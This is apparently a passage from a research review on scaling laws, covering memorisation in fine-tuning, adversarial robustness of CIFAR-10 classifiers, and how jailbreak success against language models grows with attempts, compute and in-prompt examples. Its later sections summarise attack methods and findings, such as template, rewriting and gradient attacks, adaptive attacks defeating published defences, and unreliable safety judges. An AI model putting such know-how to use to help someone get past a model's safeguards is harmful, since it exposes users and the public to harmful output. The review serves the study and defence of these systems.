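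Borkar and colleagues did not hold out a model size, but their precision and recall figures allow a rough test. The memorisation rate on the second sample of text equals precision times the share of texts inspected, divided by recall. On code, the rates from smallest to largest model are 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.7%, 4.4% and 8.1%. A power law fitted to the first four predicts 4.9% for the 14B model, far below the actual 8.1%. On chats it predicts 11.0% and the actual rate is 15.3%, while on web pages it predicts 0.16% and the actual rate is 0.18%. A log-linear law underpredicts by more in all three cases, giving 4.6% for code, 10.4% for chats and 0.10% for web pages.

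The power law is the better of the two but passes the extrapolation test only on web pages. On code and chats, growth speeds up with size even on logarithmic axes. The researchers conclude that memorisation grows more slowly than the number of parameters. This is true over the whole range, but on code the rate nearly doubled between 7B and 14B. Random variation between runs doesn't seem to explain the wide intervals, since refitting with different seeds for the three smaller models barely changed the exponents. However, the 7B and 14B points each come from a single run, and five sizes are too few to determine the curve's shape.

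### Learning rate and stopping point

All of these runs lasted one epoch and used the same learning rate for every model size. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *TRAP* that both choices could affect the exponents. They fine-tuned small Pythia models on documents containing private details and measured memorisation by how well membership inference worked on those details, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

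In these experiments, larger models generally memorised more when training continued long after the loss on unseen text had stopped improving. When training stopped at the lowest loss on unseen text, as a careful developer would choose to do, model size had no consistent effect. On student essays, the result depended on the learning rate. The 1-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 70M and 160M models when all three used the same rate, but less than the 70M model when its rate was ten times lower than theirs. Developers often lower the rate for larger models, so Borkar's exponents may partly measure the effect of training a large model at a rate suited to a smaller one.

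Two other tasks gave different results. On medical cases, where the model could memorise which diagnosis belonged to which invented patient number, larger models memorised more under both stopping rules, most clearly with only 20 cases. On invented job applications, where the model had to produce an applicant's ID number, models of three sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters scored about 0.25 at the best stopping point and about 0.55 after much longer training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that, for this task, size mostly changes how fast memorisation happens. They advise stating the learning rate and stopping rule with any claim about scale.

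Their experiments also show that a text's risk of being memorised depends on the rest of the training data. They planted 20 examples with random four-digit secrets among about 2,000 ordinary ones. The model memorised these secrets far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone, because the ordinary examples kept improving the average loss, so training ran for roughly ten epochs instead of one. Measurements taken from the original model, like those in Borkar's classifier, cannot capture this effect. Borkar and colleagues similarly found that, among texts with nearly the same starting loss and the same response to a training step, the ones that Pythia memorised usually shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data.

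### Pretraining remains open

The new classifier changes part of the 2023 conclusion because it can flag texts that the small model did not memorise, so the length of the small model's list no longer limits recall. A small model can therefore give useful warning about a larger one if the developer uses it to learn what memorable text looks like, rather than assuming the larger model will memorise only the same texts. But for predictions from one model size to another, Borkar and colleagues report only AUC and not recall, which is what someone protecting private data most needs to know.

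None of this carries over directly to pretraining, which starts from random parameters, so a developer has no finished model whose responses they could measure. Pretraining also uses far more data, about 300 billion tokens in Pythia's case, which is over 2,000 times as many as in each of Borkar's fine-tuning sets. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still list the 2023 question as an open problem.

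Eichin's team found signs that it might be possible to predict early in a pretraining run which texts a model will memorise. In Pythia 1B, the loss on texts that the model would eventually memorise diverged from the loss on similar texts within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. They then split the changes in each text's loss into the effect of training on that text and the effects of everything else. Training on a memorised text moved the parameters unusually directly towards reproducing it. For texts with many copies, training on other data kept undoing this, which would explain why a model needs to see such texts repeatedly to memorise them. The undoing was weaker in larger models, but larger models did not memorise faster, which contradicts earlier work on pretraining and differs from the job-application result in fine-tuning.

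By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, a simple classifier using these measurements and the loss was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. For the 6.9B model, accuracy was 88.3% with the measurements and 77.3% without them, so loss alone predicts memorisation less accurately as models grow.

These results come from only 128 texts per model, half of them memorised, and the gap for the 1B model is eight texts. Real training data is much less balanced. If 1% of texts are memorised and a classifier is right 90% of the time on both memorised and unmemorised texts, it correctly flags 900 of 100,000 texts and wrongly flags 9,900. Eichin and colleagues say that computing their measurements for a whole training set is infeasible, and they present the classifier as a check on their explanation rather than a working tool.

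## Adversarial robustness in image classifiers

The first scaling laws for adversarial vulnerability came from image classifiers, where researchers can state exactly what an attacker may do. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The attacker alters a photograph slightly and succeeds if the classifier then picks the wrong class.

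### The attacker's limit and the training objective

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. In the standard test, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The limit is supposed to ensure that a person would still give the altered picture its original label.

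The perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, with all numbers scaled to run from 0 to 1. Researchers call a perturbation within such a limit norm-bounded.

In adversarial training, the developer looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the classifier, L is the loss and E is an average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the most harmful allowed change δ to each image. The developer solves the outer minimisation by choosing parameters θ that keep the loss low despite those changes. Fixing δ at zero gives ordinary training.

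Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The method starts from a random allowed perturbation and computes a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, then brings any that have passed the limit back to it. After ten rounds, the developer updates the model's parameters using the attacked image.

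This makes training take much more compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures compute in forward passes, where one pass means running the model once on an image. An ordinary training step takes about 3 passes. An adversarial step takes about 27, and the ten rounds of attack account for 20 of them.

### How researchers score robust accuracy

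Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require testing every allowed perturbation, but there are too many because each of an image's 3,072 numbers can take 17 values. Researchers instead run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that use either the model's gradients or only its outputs. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

The AutoAttack score is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a fifth attack might succeed where its four attacks failed. A single PGD attack with 40 steps takes much less compute than AutoAttack but gives scores about one point higher.

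RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their AutoAttack scores. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Many of the best models were also very large, so it was unclear how much of the progress came from scale.

### The law of robustness

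Theory gives a reason to expect robust models to be large. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If this constant is small, a small perturbation cannot change the output much.

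Suppose a model has p parameters and n training examples, each made up of d numbers. If its training error is below the level of the noise in the labels, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and ε is how far the error is below it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a model with 50,000 parameters has roughly enough to fit them. The square root is then about 55. Bringing it down to 1 takes nd parameters, or about 154 million.

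The proof first bounds the probability that a single function with Lipschitz constant L matches random labels. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so its chance of matching n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², or nd when L = 1.

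The theorem requires isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, but nobody knows whether real photographs do. The theorem also requires noisy labels, since a small, smooth model might fit clean ones perfectly. The parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes to them must change the function only slightly. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open, where the weights can be arbitrarily large.

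The theorem shows that a smooth fit needs many parameters, but it does not show that a model with many parameters will learn one and be robust. Even a smooth fit may be useless on new images. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough by placing a small smooth bump at each training point, whose height equals that point's label. This function fits all the training data and has a low Lipschitz constant, but it outputs zero far from the training points.

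The theorem also measures perturbations by straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), while the CIFAR-10 test uses the largest change to any single pixel value. The theorem's conclusion doesn't apply if developers stop training before the error falls below the noise level.

Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared the law with published results on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They assumed that the images effectively vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, so a robust model would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Robust ImageNet models at the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke describe their estimates as highly speculative.

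### What the 2026 theory adds

A classifier's Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because multiplying all its internal scores by ten raises the constant tenfold without changing any predictions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Fitting noisy data while keeping this distance large again takes on the order of nd parameters. In small experiments on CIFAR-10, the distance grew as networks got wider and then levelled off, though these networks classified only about half the test images correctly. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether on the order of nd parameters is also enough under suitable training.

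Robust generalisation means that a model which resists attacks on its training images also resists them on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke called its connection to their law "a fantastic open problem", which More, Das and colleagues (2026) address in *Does Order Matter*. They find that the minimum Lipschitz constant for all smooth functions considered together still grows as n^(1/d), the rate that Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved without assuming isoperimetry in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For functions with low robust loss, the minimum also depends on the size of the perturbation.

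For images, n^(1/d) barely grows. With d = 3,072, a million times more data raises it by less than half a percent. The new bounds also don't depend directly on the number of parameters, so a developer can't use them to work out how large a robust model must be. More and colleagues report no experiments.

In a much simpler setting, there is a guarantee that capacity helps. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied a one-layer model with linear attention that learns to fit straight-line relationships from N examples. They allowed an adversary to shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ and proved that

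worst-case error ≤ normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term that shrinks as 1/N

where m is the size of each attention head, their measure of capacity, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. They conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows at least as fast as √m, so heads four times as large would tolerate twice the shift. But the term with ρ² doesn't contain m, so for large shifts the bound stops improving however big the heads are. They also conclude that the number of extra examples needed grows with ρ².

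On synthetic tasks with m between 4 and 1,024, the measured exponent was 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. Tests on 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters agreed with the prediction only qualitatively. The adversary here changes the task rather than altering pixels or writing a jailbreak.

### Poor returns from compute

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much robustness extra compute buys. They adversarially trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying model size, training length, the number of attack rounds and whether the training data included a million synthetic images. They then took the best model at each level of compute and fitted a power law, which gave

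robust accuracy ∝ FLOPs^0.01

With this exponent, ten times the compute raises robust accuracy by 2.3% of its value, for example from 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

The fit explained 76% of the variation over a hundredfold range of compute, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation. If the exponent were exactly 0.01, going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the compute. The published exponent has only one significant digit, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.005, which would require about 25 trillion times the compute, to 0.015, which would require about 30,000 times.

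The best of the 320 models scored 60.14%, and the largest runs used roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, judging by their size and length. The following year, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a record model using over 10^21 FLOPs. The power law predicts about 62% for that much compute, but the model scored 73.71%.

Most of the prediction error probably comes from the training data, since the record model saw 500 million images, nearly all synthetic. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that runs with synthetic data scaled much better, but their single curve couldn't account for how much more synthetic data later developers would use. Their training set-up may also have been weaker than the best available. When they repeated a published recipe, they scored 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58% and could not find the reason.

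Predictions were more successful for training recipes left out of the fit. A model built from decision trees accurately predicted their scores from features such as parameter count, loss function and use of synthetic data. But it had trained on similar recipes, so this was much easier than predicting a larger run.

### A compute-optimal law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues adapted the loss law of Hoffmann's team. They trained eight sizes of a standard image classifier, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from seven image generators. For the quality of the generated images, they used FID, a score that compares their statistics with those of real images, where 0 is a perfect match. Their main formula is

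L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

D is the number of images, and L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images. B′ and E′ depend on FID, so poor synthetic data both slows improvement and raises the lowest achievable loss.

They fitted the formula to data from four of the generators and used it to predict the results for two others. It predicted them well, even though one of the two had an FID of 14.26 and the worst FID among the four was 6.79. The formula fitted badly when they included the seventh generator, which had an FID of 35.54, so they developed a more complicated formula that could handle all seven.

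The compute estimate also changes, from 6ND to about 7,822ND. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine. The rest arises because this type of image classifier applies each parameter at many positions in the image.

With good synthetic data, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 3 times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images, which is similar to what Hoffmann's team found for language. With the worst generator, a simpler method gave exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for images, because adding bad images helps less than enlarging the model.

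Training runs support the scaling law's predicted best split of compute between model size and data. The previous record-holder from the same family of classifiers had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Using the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. Their largest run, which used five times as many images as any run used to fit the law, set the record of 73.71%. All of these runs used one type of classifier on one small dataset, so it is unclear how well the law's constants transfer to other settings.

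### The predicted ceiling at 90%

The same law implies that no amount of compute will make these models fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues set FID to 0, let model size and data grow without limit, and converted the remaining loss to accuracy, which gave a ceiling of about 90%. Getting close to that ceiling would take around 10^30 FLOPs, about a billion times the compute of their record run. That much computation would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

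The estimated ceiling on robustness depends heavily on the choice of formula. For one of the better generators, the two formulas that include a minimum loss put it at 0.55 and 0.56. The researchers also fitted a plain power law in compute, which has no such minimum, and it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs. All three formulas fit the existing runs reasonably well, so the runs alone cannot show whether there is a ceiling.

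The researchers also estimated how accurately people classify the attacked images. They gave the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. The three people identified about 64% of them correctly on average. If people also got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

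People failed on many of these images because the attack had changed what the picture showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal, and most participants made the same mistake as the model. For these images, the model's answer may be more sensible than the original label.

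Removing the invalid images raises the record model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. Much of the apparent ceiling therefore comes from the test. The problem is the metric more than scale, because a model that matched human judgement perfectly would still lose points when labels no longer fit the images.

The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive but could be a coincidence. The human sample was only three people from the research team, and the 727 invalid images make up only 7.3% of the test set, which alone would put the ceiling nearer 93%. The share of invalid images may also change as models improve. Earlier work found that attacks on robust models fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so attacks on a better model could make more of the test images look like something else.

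*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites both CIFAR-10 studies as evidence that scale alone does not make image classifiers fully robust to adversarial attacks, and asks whether adversarial training scales better in language models.

### Where the record stands in 2026

The record on RobustBench has risen by only 1.57 points since Bartoldson and colleagues made their forecast, and the improvement came from modifying a finished model rather than from scale. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the 73.71% model and, wherever an internal signal was close to its average over the training data, replaced it with that average. This removes small variations that the model hardly needs but an attacker can exploit. Robust accuracy rose to 75.28% with almost no extra computation, and clean accuracy was nearly unchanged.

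That model still led the leaderboard in July 2026, when Bunzel (2026) surveyed it for *VanillaBench*. The model's clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Across the 98 robust models listed for this test, clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar design.

The record is consistent with the 2024 forecast that scaling would bring only slow gains, but it is weak evidence for that forecast. All 98 models date from 2018 to 2024, so the lack of progress may only mean that few people are still working on the problem. A real test would need a training run with perhaps ten or a hundred times more compute. The record of 75.28% is also too far below 90% to show whether the ceiling exists.

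A newer result suggests that a different design could improve robustness without adversarial training. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from units that behave like coupled oscillators and pull one another towards a consistent state. It scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 with no attacked images in its training data. The oscillators start from random positions, so the researchers used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages over 20 random draws. They say the score isn't directly comparable with RobustBench's, so it doesn't count as a new record.

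Their results also show that accuracy on clean images can be a poor predictor of robustness. Increasing the dimension of each oscillator from 2 to 4 improved accuracy on clean images but sharply reduced it on attacked ones.

Developers can also use extra compute when a model answers, instead of during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this helps models that process both images and text resist attacks on the images. A model with only light adversarial training gained little under strong attacks, but it improved noticeably when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16/255. At that limit, even models with no adversarial training improved.

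## How attack success grows with the attacker's effort

Researchers let someone attacking an image classifier change each pixel value only slightly. Nothing similar limits what a person can type into a chatbot, so researchers limit the attacker's effort instead.

### Why a success rate needs a budget

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring how much effort an attack takes. In the paper's example, someone asks two chatbots for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it immediately, and the other refuses nine times before writing it. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a success rate of 100%. Cryptographers already measure effort when they rate a cipher by its work factor, the computation needed to break it.

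The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. A language model trained to write attacks did better on the first attempt than simple random changes to the text of the request, but the random changes were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts per request, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained attacker on 75.2%.

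### How judges of success go wrong

It would take people too long to read 1,000 answers to each of 159 requests, so researchers use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, kept only the answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but the counts are clear.) On a balanced selection of the same answers, four other automated judges averaged only slightly better than chance.

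This was a hard test because the sample included only answers that one judge had already flagged as successful attacks, which left out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. The error rate of about half therefore can't be generalised to everything a chatbot writes. But an attack success rate is calculated from the number of flagged answers, so these are the errors that matter for it.

Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's errors. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then after 1,000 attempts per request the judge will have flagged at least one answer for 63% of the requests. This false success rate would rise smoothly with the number of attempts, and a researcher could fit a scaling law to it.

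The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate by more than most changes to the model would. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) had two judges assess the same answers. One flagged 4.4% of them as harmful and the other 0.3%. In a blind check of 500 answers, human reviewers confirmed 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

Judges also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge could miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful answers when only the style of the answers changed. Some judges missed every harmful answer when the researchers altered the text to fool them.

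Human labels have limits too. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked. This tests safety training reasonably well but overstates how much help an attacker would get.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Developers often test a new defence on published attacks that worked on earlier models. These attacks were not designed to beat the new defence, and its developers may even have trained on them. A real attacker can study the defence and change tactics, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

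Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences. Two of the defences change how the prompt presents the user's task to keep the model focused on it. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an automated search that adjusted to each defence succeeded over 95% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judging errors do not explain the difference. They also ran a contest with over 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario they tried.

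As with image classifiers, a measured attack success rate is therefore only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, provided the judge is accurate. This is a serious problem when plotting robustness against model size. Newer and larger models may resist a fixed set of attacks more often only because their developers had seen those attacks.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors. Ehghaghi and colleagues think a defender can reasonably settle for making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Which view is right seems to depend on the attacker. Cost may stop a spammer, but it is unlikely to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

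### What an attack costs in compute

To compare how much compute attacks use, Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted risk-compute curves, with the average FLOPs used per request on one axis and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded on the other. They allowed up to ten steps, where a step is one new prompt and the model's answer. The FLOPs include those used by the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

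The table shows the results of three attacks, tested with 200 harmful requests on three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The gradient-based attack uses the target model's parameters to calculate which changes to the prompt should help. The rewriting attack uses a second language model to revise the prompt after each failure. The template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made framings. A TFLOP is a trillion floating-point operations.

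| Model | Gradient: TFLOPs for 50% success | Rewriting: TFLOPs for 50% | Templates: TFLOPs for 50% | Gradient: success in ten steps | Rewriting: success in ten steps | Templates: success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

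The computation needed to reach 50% success rises 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for the gradient-based attack, but only 2.8-fold for templates. These ratios reflect the computation each token takes as well as how hard the model is to attack. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each token takes about 15 times the computation. Much of the 20-fold rise would happen even if the attack needed the same number of steps on both models.

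The compute accounting also exaggerates the contrast between attacks. Each gradient-based step runs the target more than 100 times, so the compute it uses depends mostly on the target's size. A template step runs the target once and then runs the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target's size. The compute needed for template attacks would therefore grow more slowly with model size than the compute for gradient-based attacks, even if resistance didn't change.

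Success after an equal number of steps is a better measure of resistance because it doesn't depend on how much compute each step takes. By this measure, the larger model is harder to break with gradient attacks, whose success rate falls from 99% to 73%. But the rate falls only to 94% for template attacks and 97% for rewriting attacks, so an attacker can use either of those instead.

None of these attacks takes enough compute to deter a determined attacker. Running the gradient-based attack over the 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. Attackers can also optimise their prompts on a smaller model than the one they are targeting. Prompts that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on the 0.5B model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, although that rate soon levelled off.

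Training affected the compute needed for a successful attack more than model size did. The researchers compared four 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3, an open model, taken after successive stages of training. Template attacks needed 9.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% success on the version with no instruction or safety training, 52.4 after training on example answers, 40.9 after training on preferences between answers, and 25.7 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

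Safety training can make a model more resistant to one kind of attack but more vulnerable to another. In a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75% of requests, but the gradient-based attack's rose from 36% to 67%. The extra training used adversarial prompts written in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings that gradient-based attacks produce.

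These curves stop at ten steps and 8 billion parameters, and the attacks do not adapt to each model's defences. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses a saturating exponential to describe how success grows with attacker compute across four types of attack. Success approaches a ceiling, and each fixed addition of compute halves the remaining distance to it. The paper also reports that prompting-based attacks achieve more success per unit of compute than optimisation-based ones.

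### Where the power law in attempts comes from

In 2024, two research teams found the same pattern in unrelated work. One gave language models many attempts at problems in mathematics and programming, and the other made many attempts to jailbreak models with text, images and audio. In both cases, the average success rate after k attempts roughly followed

−log(success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

where a and b are constants. When success is close to 100%, the left side is nearly equal to the share of cases still unbroken, so that share follows a power law too.

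Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is puzzling here. If each attempt on a given request succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. With p = 10%, for example, ten attempts all fail 35% of the time, and 100 attempts all fail only 0.003% of the time.

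The answer is that p varies between requests. If f(p) is the density of requests with per-attempt success rate p, the share still unbroken after k attempts is

S(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1

After k attempts, nearly every request with p far above 1/k has fallen, and nearly every request with p far below 1/k has survived. S(k) is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k. Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) when p is near zero. The share below 1/k is then proportional to k^(−b), and the full calculation gives

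S(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

For example, if the per-attempt success rate p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, its density is 0.5/√p, so C and b are both 0.5. Γ(0.5) is about 1.772, which gives S(k) ≈ 0.886/√k. The mean per-attempt success rate is one in three, but 10% of requests have a rate below 1%, and 1% have a rate below 0.01%. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every request had the mean rate.

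| Attempts per request | Still unbroken, exact | 0.886/√k | Still unbroken if every p were 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 88.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 28.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 8.9% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 2.8% | practically zero |

With this spread in difficulty across requests, cutting the share still unbroken to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts, because early attempts break the easy requests and the remaining ones get harder.

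Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against the 2024 jailbreak data, which covered 159 requests to versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama. Success on each request followed the exponential curve, while the average over requests usually followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B, however, average success rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of requests with p near zero to slow the average's rise.

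### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

The derivation suggests a way to forecast. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts on each request, fitted a Beta distribution to the results, and extended the curve with

S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of attempts made, N is the number of attempts to forecast for, and α is the first parameter of the Beta distribution, which corresponds to b. If 100 attempts all fail on 40% of requests and α is 0.5, then 1,000 attempts should all fail on about 12.6%.

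Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the forecasts of success after 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The worst was 6 points too low. A simpler method, which treats the success rate observed on each request as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. Its error is larger because it gives a rate of zero to any request on which all 100 attempts failed, and so predicts that further attempts will fail too.

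This is a proper held-out test, and the law predicts the results well, but it extrapolates only in the number of attempts. Anyone using it must refit α for each model, attack and judge, so it can't forecast attack success on a larger model that doesn't exist yet.

### Does the power law last?

A power law requires some requests to have a success rate arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what happens when an attack is strong enough to give even the safest request some minimum chance of failure. The unbroken share then follows

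S(k) ≈ C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk)

The exponent ν corresponds to b, and μ depends on the minimum. If the minimum is zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. Otherwise, the exponential factor eventually dominates. In the Beta example, suppose a stronger attack gives every attempt an extra, independent 1% chance of success. This multiplies the unbroken share after k attempts by 0.99^k. The share is then 3.2% instead of 8.8% after 100 attempts, and about one in a million instead of 2.8% after 1,000.

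In their experiments, attack success against open Llama and OLMo models grew polynomially when the researchers used plain requests, and faster when they added text optimised to break the model. Even with the added text, growth stayed close to a power law for a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, but clearly departed from one for Llama 3.2 3B. They conclude that stronger models keep the slower growth. That may be true, but they compared only one stronger model with one weaker one, and the two differ in much more than strength.

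Biroli disagrees with both accounts. He argues that there is no fixed exponent and that the switch to exponential growth can come from testing too few requests. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. He instead assumes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. This distribution has fewer requests with p near zero than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps growing slowly.

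Biroli fitted this model to 300 answers to each of 100 randomly altered versions of every request. On two Qwen models, its predictions of the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts, each with a newly altered version, were accurate to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller model the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so Feng and colleagues' good results at 1,000 don't rule out Biroli's version. The attack was unusual because it mostly added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't do to a commercial chatbot.

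The sample-size explanation is that any finite test set contains a hardest request, and once an attacker has made enough attempts to break all the others, the average follows that request's exponential curve. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the switch came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. But these experiments did not use optimised text of the kind that Halder and colleagues added, and Biroli's model does not cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step. Each explanation could be correct in its own setting. Repeating the stronger attacks on several thousand requests would help to distinguish them, because a true minimum would produce the switch after about the same number of attempts regardless of the number of requests.

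The dispute matters most to defenders when attackers can make many attempts. All these curves are close together at 100 attempts, but at a million the success rate depends almost entirely on a few very resistant requests, which researchers have the least data about.

### More examples in one prompt

Attackers can also put more effort into a single attempt by filling the prompt with examples of a model doing what they want. Research in 2024 found that the negative log-probability of the harmful answer also followed an approximate power law, falling as the number of examples grew.

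Suppose this quantity is 4 nats with one example and the exponent is −0.5. The probability of the harmful answer is then 1.8% with one example, 37% with 16 and 78% with 256. Adding examples raises p itself, because the model picks up the pattern from its prompt, whereas making more attempts leaves p unchanged. The derivation above therefore doesn't explain this law.

### The defender's thinking time

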